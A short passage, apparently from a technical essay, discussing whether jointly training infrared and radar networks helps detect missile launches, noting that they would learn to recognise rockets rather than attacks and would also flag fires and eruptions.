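Even with perfect matching, the networks would learn to recognise rockets, not attacks. The method would add little, because an ordinary classifier trained on the archive's labelled launches can already recognise rockets.

Training infrared and radar networks together could be more useful when a new satellite enters service and has no labelled archive. Each network can work alone after training, so the infrared network could score tracks in the first minutes of flight, before any radar detects the missile. Designers could instead pair the new satellite with an older one that views the same area from a different angle. Both would record the missile while its engines were burning, but sunlight reflected from a cloud would often reach only one of them. Both would also detect fires and volcanic eruptions, so the networks would learn to flag those along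 with rockets.
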